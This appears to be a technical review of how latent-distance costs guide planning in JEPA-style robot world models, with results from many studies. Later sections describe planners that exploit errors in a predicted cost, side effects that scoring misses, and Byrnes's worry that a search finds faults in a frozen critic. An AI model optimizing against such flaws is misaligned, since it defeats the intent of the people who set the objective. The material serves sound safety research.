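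A much larger predictor raises success rates but doesn't remove the need for subgoals. Zholus and colleagues kept the L1 energy, used a newer frozen encoder, and trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. Their planner searches five steps ahead, with 4,096 samples per round, and receives one goal photograph. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, held it up until the end in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The smallest model's rates were 30%, 2% and 17%. The paper reports 30 trials per task, which can't produce rates such as 2%, so the sample sizes behind the lifting results are unclear. On pick-and-place, the model with 2 billion parameters did slightly better (31%) than the largest.

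To make the goal photographs, an operator ran a preset arm motion and put the object in the gripper by hand, so even one photograph required someone to stage the result before the robot could attempt it. The model receives images from an outside camera and a wrist camera, but the designers gave the wrist view a weight of zero in the energy for the real-robot trials. A difference visible only from the wrist, such as a poor grip on the far side of a cup, would not have changed the energy.

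He and colleagues set tasks that require a detour. In one, the robot has to move a cup out of the way before it can open a drawer. They trained V-JEPA 2-AC further on 180 demonstrations with a small B601-RS arm, then gave every method 360 more robot episodes to learn from. Their method, RS-JEPA, has an upper level that proposes subgoals, like HWM. HWM's upper level predicts how the world will change, whereas RS-JEPA's predicts where the lower-level planner will end up if it pursues a given subgoal. It learns this from the robot's attempts, including failed ones. The table shows successes out of 20.

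| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | HWM | RS-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Open a drawer blocked by a cup | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Take an object out of a closed drawer | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Clean a table | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Put rings on a peg in order | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Insert a peg after the limit on each move is halved | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Total of 120 | 24 | 30 | 64 |

The three methods perform almost equally at stacking cups, which needs no detour. At the blocked drawer, HWM kept pulling the drawer against the cup, pursuing a subgoal that would have been sensible if the arm could have reached it. Before its practice episodes, RS-JEPA succeeded in only 26 trials, so nearly all of its improvement came from learning what the lower level could do.

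On the same type of arm, Hu and colleagues had 60 successes in 100 trials with the latent distance and 85 with a trained energy. Across the trials in this section, planners with usable subgoals succeeded at simple handling of one object roughly half to four-fifths of the time. With a single photograph and no subgoals, the methods tested here still fail most of the time at pick-and-place and tasks with several stages.

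Automatic subgoals also make the objective harder to interpret. Anyone could see from the three photographs that people gave V-JEPA 2-AC roughly what the robot would try to do. RS-JEPA searches over codes of 4 to 16 numbers, and a network expands each code into an embedding that serves as the next subgoal. A person would need a decoder to see what the embedding depicts, and its output can be misleading. The decoder that Zholus and colleagues built to visualize predictions has to fill in three video frames for each frame the world model predicts, so a smooth movement in the video is weak evidence that the planner's latent states contained it.

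### What success says about the energy

The trials show that a distance between embeddings can guide a real robot arm to a useful result in new rooms. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because the encoder learned from internet video and nobody trained its distances to measure progress in moving cups. For short movements toward a nearby goal, the lowest-energy actions the search could find often came close to doing what people wanted.

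However, a success rate depends on the whole system, not just the energy. Zholus and colleagues used the same energy formula and search settings for all their models, and success at grasping rose from 30% to 67% as the predictor grew. The smaller models often opened the gripper by accident after a grasp, while those with 2 billion parameters or more kept it closed. The goal photograph described the task equally well in both cases. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence against an objective, and a high one may partly reflect good subgoals or a well-placed camera.

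A successful trial is also weak evidence about what else would minimize the energy. Suppose the goal image shows a cup on a coaster, and someone later puts a phone on the table. Pushing the phone off the table would bring the scene closer to the goal, because the phone isn't in the image. If the experimenters score only the cup's position, a trial in which the robot places the cup correctly counts as a success whether the phone stays on the table or ends up on the floor.

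The robot might leave the phone alone only because its search never included a move that would push it. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated single moves of limited length, usually toward an object specified by a subgoal photograph. A planner that searches further ahead could find the push, and so could one that uses its remaining steps to lower the energy after the cup is in place. Good behavior with a weak search is therefore poor evidence of how the robot would behave with a stronger one, and increasing the horizon from one to five has already made the search considerably stronger.

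Experimenters could learn more from the same trials by recording the energy of the final camera frame, computed from the real image rather than a prediction. If a failed trial ends with lower energy than a successful one for the same goal photograph, the energy ranks the two outcomes wrongly, and better prediction or search would not fix that. If it ends with higher energy, the ranking is correct and the predictor or the search caused the failure.

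## Simulator tests of whether latent distance tracks progress

Goal-image energy is a good objective only if states closer to the goal embedding are also closer to what the person wanted. Suppose an encoder divides each image into 256 patches, and the goal photograph shows a cup on a coaster with the robot's arm beside it. For simplicity, let a single number measure how much each patch differs from the same patch in the photograph, and let the energy be the average of these numbers.

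| | Patches that differ | Difference in each | Energy | Energy if differences are squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: cup on the coaster, arm in another pose | 30 | 0.6 | 0.070 | 0.042 |
| Plan B: arm posed as in the photograph, cup in the wrong place | 12 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The planner chooses plan B because the arm fills more of the image than the cup. Squaring the differences narrowly reverses the choice. If the arm patches differed by 0.7 instead of 0.6, the planner would choose plan B under either formula.

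Three faults can make the energy rank plans wrongly. The encoder may drop something that matters, as in the physical representation laziness described earlier. The distance metric may give the wrong weight to information the encoder kept. Or the goal photograph may include things nobody cares about, such as the pose of the arm. In the cup example, the encoder works properly and the other two faults together cause the bad choice. Each fault needs a different fix, so it matters which one a test has found.

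### LeWorldModel

Simulators are useful for this because they record where everything really is. Most of the tests below use LeWorldModel, which is small enough for many groups to retrain. It has about 15 million parameters, and Maes and colleagues trained it on one graphics card in a few hours. Its training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ · SIGReg

The first term of the loss is the prediction error. The regularizer, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes projections that don't follow a bell curve. The loss does not require the distance between two embeddings to grow with the distance between the states they represent, but the planner uses the squared distance between embeddings as its only cost.

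Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on Push-T, the cube-moving task Cube, Reacher, in which a two-joint arm moves to a target pose, and Two-Room, in which a dot has to use a doorway to change rooms. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and succeeded in 96% of Push-T trials, but it did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM on Two-Room, which looks like the easiest of the four tasks. Maes and colleagues suspect the predictor, the planning procedure and SIGReg, the last because it pushes representations of a world with very few dimensions of variation to fill a 192-dimensional latent space.

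### False basins in Two-Room

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, examined these failures by mapping the cost without a predictor or search. They placed the dot at each of 1,882 grid positions, encoded the resulting image, and computed its squared distance to the goal embedding.

The maps show the expected basin of low cost around the goal, but also false basins far from it. In every failed episode, the dot got stuck in one region until time ran out. In three failures that You and colleagues examined closely, it stopped 83 to 109 pixels from the goal. Two of those stopping places were among the lowest-cost 5% of positions on the map.

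For one pair of start and goal positions, they also compared the cost with the length of the shortest walkable path. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. An episode counts as a success once the dot is within 16 pixels of the goal, so the cost tracked path length closely only in an area where the episode had already succeeded.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found much the same thing in a separate reproduction. Average latent distance rose with true distance at first, was nearly flat by about 80 units, and fell slightly beyond 120. The fall was only about 4%, so the flat stretch is probably the bigger problem. A planner that looks 25 steps ahead toward a goal 100 steps away has to choose between intermediate states that all have nearly the same cost. Of the 37 failures at that range, 26 ended farther from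 the goal than they had started. The weights that Maes and colleagues released show the same pattern.

Two-Room isolates the distance metric unusually well. The image depends only on the dot's position, so it can't contain anything irrelevant. The encoder also keeps the position, since Singh's linear readout of the embedding explained 99% of the variation in it. If latent distance still fails to track progress, the remaining explanation is the formula that turns two embeddings into a distance.

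You and colleagues think that the embeddings lie near a manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions inside the 192-dimensional space. A straight line between two points can leave such a surface, just as a tunnel between two cities is shorter than any road. Their Neighborhood Graph Cost measures distance along the surface instead:

1. Encode 5,000 frames from the training recordings.
2. Link two frames if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbors in latent space.
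3. Compute the shortest route through these links between every pair of frames.
4. To score a plan, attach its predicted final state and the goal to nearby frames and measure the shortest route between them. If the two are already neighbors, use the straight-line distance.

The encoder, the predictor and the search stay the same. The table shows success rates in percent for the nearest and farthest goals in each task. The number of steps is how many the recorded demonstration took to reach the goal.

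| Task | Steps to the goal | Squared distance | Distance along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 25 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Two-Room | 75 | 27.3 | 94.6 |
| Reacher | 25 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Reacher | 100 | 80.6 | 100.0 |
| Cube | 25 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| Cube | 100 | 34.8 | 50.6 |
| Push-T | 25 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Push-T | 100 | 12.8 | 27.9 |

The gains are largest for distant goals, as expected from the maps. Several checks support the explanation. Sampling four times as many plans raised success with the squared distance by at most 3.2 points. Keeping the graph's frames but using straight-line distances between them removed most of the benefit, so the improvement doesn't come mainly from keeping plans close to familiar states.

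In another check, You and colleagues replaced the predictor with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact. On Two-Room, success with the squared distance fell slightly, from 92% to 84% for the nearest goals and from 24% to 19% for the farthest. The dot often stopped beside the doorway, where moving toward the goal would have raised the true cost. The learned predictor's errors may sometimes have made the right move seem to have a lower cost than it did. Accurate prediction clearly didn't fix the objective, though the drop could partly be chance because the test used only 100 pairs of positions.

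Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, offer a rival explanation for some failures of such planners. A controller may score a plan by its last step but carry out only the beginning, so it never reaches the step that was scored. In their tests, scoring the last step that the controller carries out fixed the failures on Push-T and Two-Room. This mismatch can't explain the results above, because the planner that You and colleagues used carries out the whole plan before planning again, and the cost maps don't involve a plan.

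The new distance makes the objective harder to check, because it depends on a table of 25 million route lengths instead of a one-line formula. Its errors can also be hard to notice. When You and colleagues halved the number of frames, the graph gained a single link through the wall between the rooms, and success at 75 steps was 22 points lower, though they caution that other links changed too. In Two-Room, a person can find a bad link by drawing every link on a floor plan, but the states of a cluttered kitchen have no such floor plan.

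Cube and Push-T remain difficult even with exact predictions and the new distance. Together, these solved 74% of the farthest goals in Cube and 36% in Push-T. You et al. suggest that contact is a likely reason. A gripper a few millimeters from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the gripper holding the cube can lift it. The goals came from the same recordings as the training data, so it isn't known whether the graph would help in an unfamiliar scene.

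### Short tasks and small distances

The squared distance does much better when the goal is within the planner's horizon. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tested it on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. They measured the distance from the goal to the frames that plans actually led to, a check that the robot trials lacked. A randomly chosen success was closer to the goal than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. When they used the model's predicted final states instead, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The low figure on these tasks was therefore due to prediction errors rather than the distance measure.

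Planning failed on Push-T for another reason. In 17 of 20 failures, a known solution had a lower predicted cost than any plan Jia and colleagues recorded from the search, so the planner had missed a plan that was better by its own cost. They chose short tasks that the planner's model could represent, so their results don't contradict the finding that false basins appear farther away.

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, took a broader approach. They started from DINO-WM and changed one design choice at a time, in simulators and on 16 videos of a real Franka arm. For the videos they didn't run the robot, but measured how closely the planned actions matched the recorded ones. These were the main results:

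| Design choice | Effect on planning |
|---|---|
| Distance formula | Squared differences beat absolute differences with every model and search method |
| Robot's own position readings | Adding them consistently helped |
| Encoder | DINOv2 and DINOv3 beat V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 |
| Size of encoder and predictor | Larger models helped on real-robot data but not in the simulators |
| Practice at multi-step prediction | Two steps worked best in the simulators and six on real-robot data |
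| Frames the predictor sees | Two were much better than one, because one doesn't show velocity |
| Search method | The cross-entropy method was best overall, while gradient descent did well on Metaworld but got stuck on the navigation tasks and Push-T |

Only the comparison of distance formulas tests the metric alone, because it leaves the model unchanged. The cup example suggests that the result may arise because squaring gives more weight to a few badly wrong patches than to many slightly wrong ones. V-JEPA 2-AC's robot trials used absolute differences, so a different formula might have improved their results.

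Without position readings, the arm on Metaworld got close to the target and then moved back and forth without settling. Terver and colleagues explain that a small movement near the goal hardly changes the embedding. This is compatible with the reliable ordering that You and colleagues found near the goal, because latent distance can rank nearby states correctly even when the differences are too small for a noisy predictor to distinguish. The two studies also used different encoders.

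The planner adds the distance between the predicted and desired readings to its cost, with a weight of 0.1. That makes sense when success depends on the agent's final position, as in Two-Room or when an arm reaches for a point. But in the cup example, it would penalize plan A even more for having the arm in the wrong pose.

Comparing encoders is less informative about the three faults, because a new encoder changes what the latent state contains, how distances behave and how easy the future is to predict. Terver and colleagues' explanation for why DINO encoders did better concerns the predictor as much as the objective. They suggest that these encoders separate objects more sharply into patches, so only a few patches change when one object moves, which makes the motion easier to learn.

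Their best combination of choices raised success from 64% to 79% on a navigation task with a wall, and from 66% to 70% on Push-T. In a simulated kitchen, it placed objects correctly in 31% of trials, compared with 33% for their retrained V-JEPA 2-AC. They also note that models that predicted long action sequences accurately didn't always plan well.

### Training on the quantities that decide success

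If small movements barely change the embedding, one remedy is to train the encoder to represent them more precisely. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, first measured the precision of existing encoders. In a cube-stacking task, a trial succeeds only if the robot's hand ends within 2 centimeters of its goal position and the cubes end within 4 centimeters of theirs. A linear readout of LeWorldModel's latent state typically misplaced the hand by 3.2 centimeters. The errors for three frozen encoders ranged from 2.1 to 4.0 centimeters, so none met the tolerance for the hand.

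Hara and Suzuki added one term to the training loss, which required a linear function to recover the quantities in the success criterion, such as the positions of the hand and the cubes, from the latent state. They applied the same function to the encoder's output and the predictor's output, because the planner compares a predicted state with an encoded goal. After training, they discarded the function and kept the original formula for the planning cost, but the added term had changed the embeddings that the formula compares.

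With every quantity in the criterion as a target, success rose from 30.1% to 35.2% on stacking, from 68.5% to 71.9% on Cube and from 91.5% to 95.0% on Push-T. On a task where the robot inserts a pod into a coffee machine, success fell by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. These gains are modest, and each comes from one training run. When Hara and Suzuki varied the weights and random seeds on stacking, the gain ranged from 1.35 to 11.35 points.

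The table shows the percentage-point change in stacking success with partial training. The goal was always a later frame from the same demonstration, so in about half the trials the cubes were already in place and only the hand had to move.

| Training target | All trials | Only the hand must move | A cube must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | −1.30 | +5.92 | −8.24 |
| Cubes | −0.40 | −7.86 | +6.76 |
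| Hand and cubes | +5.05 | +9.08 | +1.18 |

Training on the hand alone produced a result very like plan B. In trials where a cube had to move and both models failed, the new model left the hand 3.2 centimeters from its goal, compared with 5.1 for the original model, but left the cube 11.1 centimeters from its goal, compared with 9.8. The overall success rate did not reflect this because gains in one kind of trial canceled losses in the other.

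Training on the cubes alone made the hand's position easier to read from the latent state, yet the robot got worse at moving its hand to the goal. Hara and Suzuki designed the method to correct imprecision in the encoder, but this pattern seems to involve the metric too. The most likely explanation is that the training changed how much each object contributes to the distance, though Hara and Suzuki say they haven't established the mechanism.

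Results with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder show even more clearly that readout accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of an objective. Training the predictor on the hand's position halved the error in reading that position from predicted states, from 1.18 to 0.58 centimeters, but the planner's success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Neither rescaling the coordinates nor giving more weight to the directions that encode the hand restored the success rate.

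Like the bounding-box training described earlier, this method needs someone to choose the quantities and supply their values. Those choices affect every later plan, but inspecting the planning cost would not reveal them.

### What the photograph includes

None of these studies isolates the effect of irrelevant details in the goal image. Two-Room has no such details. In the other tasks, each goal image usually comes from a demonstration that reached it, so a single plan can match both the object and the arm. If the goal image is instead a person's photograph of a tidy table, a single plan may not be able to match both.

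Cube comes closest to a test, because its success criterion covers only the cube while the goal image also shows the arm. Training LeWorldModel to represent both the cube and the hand more precisely gave almost the same gain as doing so for the cube alone (3.25 points against 3.40), so the extra information about the hand did no visible harm. But the demonstrated arm pose was compatible with the correct cube position, so the planner seldom had to choose between matching the arm and placing the cube.

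A more direct experiment would use two goal photographs with the cup in the same place and the arm in different poses. If the planner put the cup in the right place for one photograph but not the other, the arm's pose would be the cause. Experimenters could also vary a phone, a shadow or a second cup between the photographs. They could instead exclude the image patches showing these things from the energy calculation, but then they would have to specify which parts of the picture matter.

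## Simulator tests of hard optimization against the predicted cost

A planner scores predicted states, so it can lower its cost by finding either actions that really bring the robot closer to the goal or actions whose results the world model predicts too favorably. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe an example of the second case in *World Models*. They trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a game where monsters throw fireballs, and it found a way of moving that made fireballs disappear in some of the model's rollouts but not in the real game.

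### Splitting the predicted cost

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of an action sequence a as

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

Here C_true is the cost of the state that the actions really lead to, and ε is the optimism, or how much better the plan looked to the model than it turned out. A gradient-based planner changes the actions in the direction

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

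The first term lowers the true cost and the second raises the optimism. The planner computes only the sum of the two terms, so it can't follow either one alone.

Suppose a robot has to drive 10 meters to a goal, but the model hasn't learned about a wall at 6 meters. The cost is the squared distance from the goal to where the robot stops.

| Planned distance | Predicted cost | True cost | Optimism |
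|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Up to the wall, every reduction in predicted cost is real. Beyond it, the whole reduction is optimism.

In the simulator tests, the true cost is still a latent distance, but the encoder computes it from an image of the real outcome. Optimism therefore measures the predictor's error, not whether latent distance is a good objective.

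Optimism in the predicted cost does no harm if it is the same for every plan, because the ranking stays the same. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) took 128 plans from the last round of a cross-entropy search and executed each one from the same simulator state. A constant error shared by all the plans for a state accounted for 35% to 83% of the variance in the cost error. On Cube, further training cut the prediction error by 23% without improving the choice of plan. Perfect predictions would have avoided a bad choice in 28% to 94% of states, depending on the model and task, while the latent distance itself caused the bad choice in at most 20%. The plans were only 25 steps long, so these results don't conflict with the false basins that appear at longer range.

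### The hierarchical model under test

CriticJEPA uses the world model from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). LeCun is a coauthor, and the model shares its name with the hierarchical architecture in the 2022 proposal. Its bottom level is LeWorldModel, and each level above has its own encoder and predictor. Each higher level re-encodes every second latent state from the level below and merges the actions in between into one macro-action. Higher levels therefore predict further ahead and tend to keep only what stays predictable over that time.

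In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a place shown in a goal image. Probes could recover the robot's position at every level, but its leg pose became harder to recover at higher levels. In another environment, so did the position of a distractor that moves by itself and sometimes jumps at random. Losing this detail helps with navigation. But a person walking around a kitchen is also hard to predict, so a guardrail term computed at the top level might be based on little information about where the person is.

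The highest level plans first. It searches for macro-actions whose last predicted state is closest to the goal embedding, then passes the first predicted state down as a subgoal. The next level plans toward that subgoal in the same way, and the bottom level produces the movements. Every level searches by gradient descent. Success on AntMaze rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three. When Zhang and colleagues planned only at the bottom level but measured the distance to the goal in the top level's latent space, success was 22%, so most of the improvement came from planning through subgoals.

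### Ninety gradient steps

Liu and colleagues froze a three-level H-JEPA and tested its planner at 720 states on AntMaze. At each state, they took the planner's plans after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps and reset the simulator to the same full physical state before executing each one. They ran each plan until the robot would normally replan, usually after 10 simulator steps, then compared the predicted and real distances to the current subgoal.

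The executed error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 gradient steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7, so by the end the model predicted an error of about 6.7 for plans whose executed error was 23.4.

Postponed progress can't explain the result, because the predicted error over the few steps tested kept falling. A good plan may sometimes postpone progress because the planner minimizes the cost at the end of its full plan, whereas this test covers only the beginning.

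The extra search was mostly wasted rather than harmful, since the plans after 90 steps were still slightly better than the initial plans. But an engineer who watched only the predicted cost would have thought the plans were improving the whole time.

More search can help. The better sampling method that Yin and colleagues tested cut failures by more than half with the same models and cost functions. Lu and colleagues found that the predictor limits the gains from more search. As they added candidate plans, the plans chosen by true outcomes kept improving, while those chosen by predicted outcomes leveled off.

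### Ranking plans from different sources

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the predictor was simply bad. At 300 states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources: gradient search from different random starts, actions from the training recordings that began in a similar latent state, and a generator that proposes actions for a given state and goal. The table shows how well the predicted errors ranked the eight plans, how often the model picked the best one (chance is 12.5%), and how the plan it picked turned out.

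| Source of plans | Rank correlation | Picked the best plan | Executed error of the pick | Mean optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same frozen predictor was moderately informative about recorded and proposed actions but useless for ranking the plans that search found using it. Part of this may be unavoidable, because search had already pushed all eight plans to a low predicted cost, so the remaining differences were probably small and hard to rank. The rise in average optimism from 1.9 to 17.4 is stronger evidence than the poor ranking, because a narrow range of plans wouldn't cause it by itself.

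Ranking was best for the recorded actions, but they still led to the worst outcomes. Liu and colleagues had matched them to the starting state but not to the goal, and good ranking helps only if the pool contains a good plan.

Recorded trajectories are the obvious data for checking a predicted cost before deployment. This model would have looked fairly reliable on them, but the test would have missed the plans that the robot was going to carry out. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a general reason. How far a planner falls short of the best plan depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans it considers, while training reduces the average error on recorded data.

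### Subgoals inside walls

H-JEPA's subgoals are intermediate objectives that no person wrote. To inspect them, Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on real observations to turn the top level's latent states into maze coordinates. The probe explained about 99.8% of the variation in position, so they could draw each subgoal on a map.

The planner solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the same 50 tasks in three runs that differed only in their random starting actions. The outcome changed between runs on 24 tasks, and for those tasks the subgoals from failed runs were compared with the subgoals from successful ones.

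| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals within 0.8 meters of a wall | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Subgoals inside a wall | 2.34% | 0.89% |

The robot can't reach a subgoal inside a wall, and anyone can see that on the map. This is the clearest case so far of people reading an objective that a planner generated. They could read it because the maze has a floor plan and position is almost linear in the latent state. Leg pose would have been much harder to read at that level.

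The rates are less useful as a warning of failure, because most subgoals in failed runs looked normal and successful runs had some bad ones too. Getting stuck may also cause bad subgoals, since a robot stuck beside a wall tends to get subgoals near that wall. The probe learned from real images, none of which shows the robot inside a wall, so its readings there are extrapolations. An engineer could still apply a simple rule, defined in meters, that rejects every subgoal that decodes to a point inside a wall.

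The repeated runs also suggest that the objective alone doesn't determine what the agent does. Almost half the tasks changed outcome between runs, even though the goal images, cost formula and world model were identical. Varying the random starts only at the top level changed the outcome of 44% of the tasks, and varying them only at the bottom level changed 38%. Using five times as many starts at the bottom level left average success about the same, at 70%.

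### Keeping the search near recorded behavior

The remedy in CriticJEPA is to use the world model mainly to compare plans and much less to construct them:

1. A generator at each level proposes many action sequences for the current state and target. It learns from recorded trajectories, treating the state that each recording reached as if it had been the goal.
2. The planner improves each proposal with a few gradient steps, or none.
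3. During these steps, an anchor adds a penalty for moving away from the proposal.
4. The frozen world model predicts the result of each plan, and the planner chooses the one with the lowest cost, without the anchor penalty.

With a_prop for the original proposal and d for the number of entries in the plan, the quantity minimized in the gradient steps is

C(a) + (0.1/d) ‖a − a_prop‖²

In the wall example, a generator trained on real drives would rarely propose a plan that goes past 6 meters, and the anchor would discourage gradient steps that extend the plan much further.

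The table shows success on AntMaze, averaged over three separately trained world models. Compute is in trillions of operations per episode.

| Planner | Standard tasks | New tasks | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA gradient search | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 |
| Best of many proposals | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.62 |
| Fewer proposals, five gradient steps | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.11 |

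Much of the gain comes from comparing proposals by their predicted cost, so that cost is clearly useful. A few gradient steps also help. On one model, success was 84.0% without them, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. The drop between two and twenty steps is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that longer optimization helped.

On Cube, a single proposal solved every task, while gradient search solved about 49%. Adding five gradient steps to a smaller pool of proposals lowered success on the two-level model to 92%. The success there came almost entirely from the generator, and the cost contributed little. Explaining the arm's movements would therefore require studying the generator and its training data, much as with the policy networks in LeCun's Mode-1. Relying on the generator is a useful safeguard when the training recordings are good, but if they contain a bad habit, the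 proposals will probably contain it too, and the cost may not penalize it.

Other remedies change the predictions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* trains the model further on situations that the planner visits and on recorded trajectories altered to make the model's errors as large as possible. Lu and colleagues average the scores of three models trained with different random seeds and penalize plans on which the models disagree. On Push-T, this raised LeWorldModel's success from 89.6% to 92.0%, whereas using three times as many samples with one model gave 89.3%. Averaging can remove only errors that the models don't share, so if all three failed to predict the wall, a plan that drove through it would still score well.

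### The same exploitation in other planners

In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch with H-JEPA on Push-T. Gradient search found plans with a median predicted cost of 16.9, while the expert's recorded actions had a predicted cost of 215.0. If the goal was the last frame of the same recording, the expert's actions had a true cost of zero, so the model greatly overestimated the cost of a plan that worked. Gradient search succeeded in 42% of trials. Learned proposals had a higher predicted cost, 73.7, and succeeded in 48%, but the difference in success rates could be due to chance.

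Five gradient steps on top of the proposals cut the predicted cost to 23.2. Success rose by 4 points on the first 150 tasks and fell by 4 on 200 new ones, so the steps probably had no effect on success. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of proposals from 1 to 32, predicted cost fell from 278.9 to 73.7 and success rose from 18.7% to 48.0%. A lower predicted cost indicated a higher success rate when it came from choosing among plausible plans, but hardly at all when it came from optimizing them further.

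Exploitation of the predicted cost doesn't require gradients. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to a frozen LeWorldModel and searched over macro-actions with the cross-entropy method. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, the hierarchy succeeded in 38.7% of trials, compared with 52.7% for the original planner. Success rose to 73.3% when they replaced the upper level's subgoals with embeddings of real future frames, so the lower level could evidently follow good subgoals but wasn't getting them from the upper level.

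They then compared the upper level's two-stage predictions with the states in the recording. The numbers are squared errors.

| Macro-actions | First subgoal | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| From the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search chose macro-actions that were predicted to end almost exactly at the goal, but their first subgoal was far from anything in the recording. Only that first subgoal goes to the lower level. An equally good alternative route would also differ from the recording, so the 0.347 alone isn't conclusive. But when Caselli and colleagues decoded the subgoals into pictures, the pictures were blurred and didn't match positions the block could reach.

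Macro-actions make this easier because they have no physical limits. An engineer can cap a hand movement at a few centimeters, but a macro-action is a list of 32 learned numbers, and most combinations may correspond to no real movement. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* therefore bounds its search with statistics from training. Caselli and colleagues searched only near macro-actions encoded from recordings. This raised success to 48.7%, and to 64.0% when the planner also followed its first sequence of subgoals without revising it. At 75 steps, following the first sequence succeeded less often than replanning (22.0% against 32.7%), presumably because errors in the early plan had more time to affect the outcome.

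The upper level of RS-JEPA, a planner by He et al., starts out optimistic because it first learns from recorded demonstrations that always reach their goals. He et al. prove that, in an idealized setting, further training on the model's own imagined outcomes can leave this optimism unchanged, while training on executed outcomes removes it. LeCun's critic could have the same problem, since its training data can include predicted states.

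### What carries over to a flawed cost

Byrnes predicted that an agent's search would seek out errors in its frozen score or its critic. In these tests the errors were in the predictor, the goals were harmless, and the worst outcome was a failed episode. But a search favors plans whose costs are underestimated, whatever the source of the error, and the tests show this happening with small models and ordinary search methods, in agents far from being able to invent technology.

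An error in the cost itself would be much harder to detect. Liu and colleagues could measure optimism because the real outcome had a different cost from the predicted one. Suppose a frozen detector gives a low cost to people on heroin drips, as in Byrnes's example. The predicted cost and the realized cost are then both low, because the same detector computes them, so optimism is zero and the test misses the error. Replanning misses it too, because a robot can't observe that its cost is measuring the wrong thing the way it can observe that it has hit a wall. Errors in the critic are easier to detect than errors in the cost but harder than errors in the predicted outcome, since later intrinsic costs will expose them, possibly too late.

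*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. Any such case can also be described as a correct model with a faulty reward. But some faulty rewards don't correspond to any prediction error, so better world models can solve only part of the specification problem.

The paper also proves that when an agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, any imperfect model is exploitable, apart from models that always agree with reality about which policy is better or that rate every policy the same. That doesn't mean a planner will find the bad policy or that it will be much worse. To limit the damage, the paper derives a safe planning horizon, within which the model and reality can't both prefer opposite policies by more than a margin ε:

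H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only to 101 steps. The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, so it doesn't directly apply to a JEPA, but it suggests that long plans need extremely accurate predictions.

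AntMaze gives little support to Byrnes's stronger worry that errors eventually outgrow real improvements and make heavily optimized plans much worse. The executed error rose only from 22.8 to 23.4 between 30 and 90 gradient steps. But the robot replanned after a few steps, so it could do little damage in between, and its possible movements were limited. The remedy also required recordings of robots that had already walked through the maze. An agent meant to do things nobody has done before would have no such recordings to stay close to.

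## Comparisons of trained costs with the hand-written distance

Better search can't help when the latent distance ranks outcomes wrongly, so several groups have kept the planner and trained a new cost. These trained costs are the closest implemented counterparts to the critic in LeCun's proposal, although most of them predict something different.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, first examined what the latent distance measures. On Two-Room with distant goals, LeWorldModel succeeded in 1.7% of episodes when planning with the squared latent distance. As in Singh's reproduction, a linear function could still recover the dot's position from the latent state, here to within about 2 pixels. But the latent directions that encode position contributed only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance between a predicted state and the goal.

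They then kept the world model and the search fixed and changed only the cost.

| Cost | Success |
|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 1.7% |
| Squared distance without the position directions | 1.7% |
| Squared distance in the position directions only | 90.8% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 94.2% |
| Network trained on the time between frames | 97.5% |

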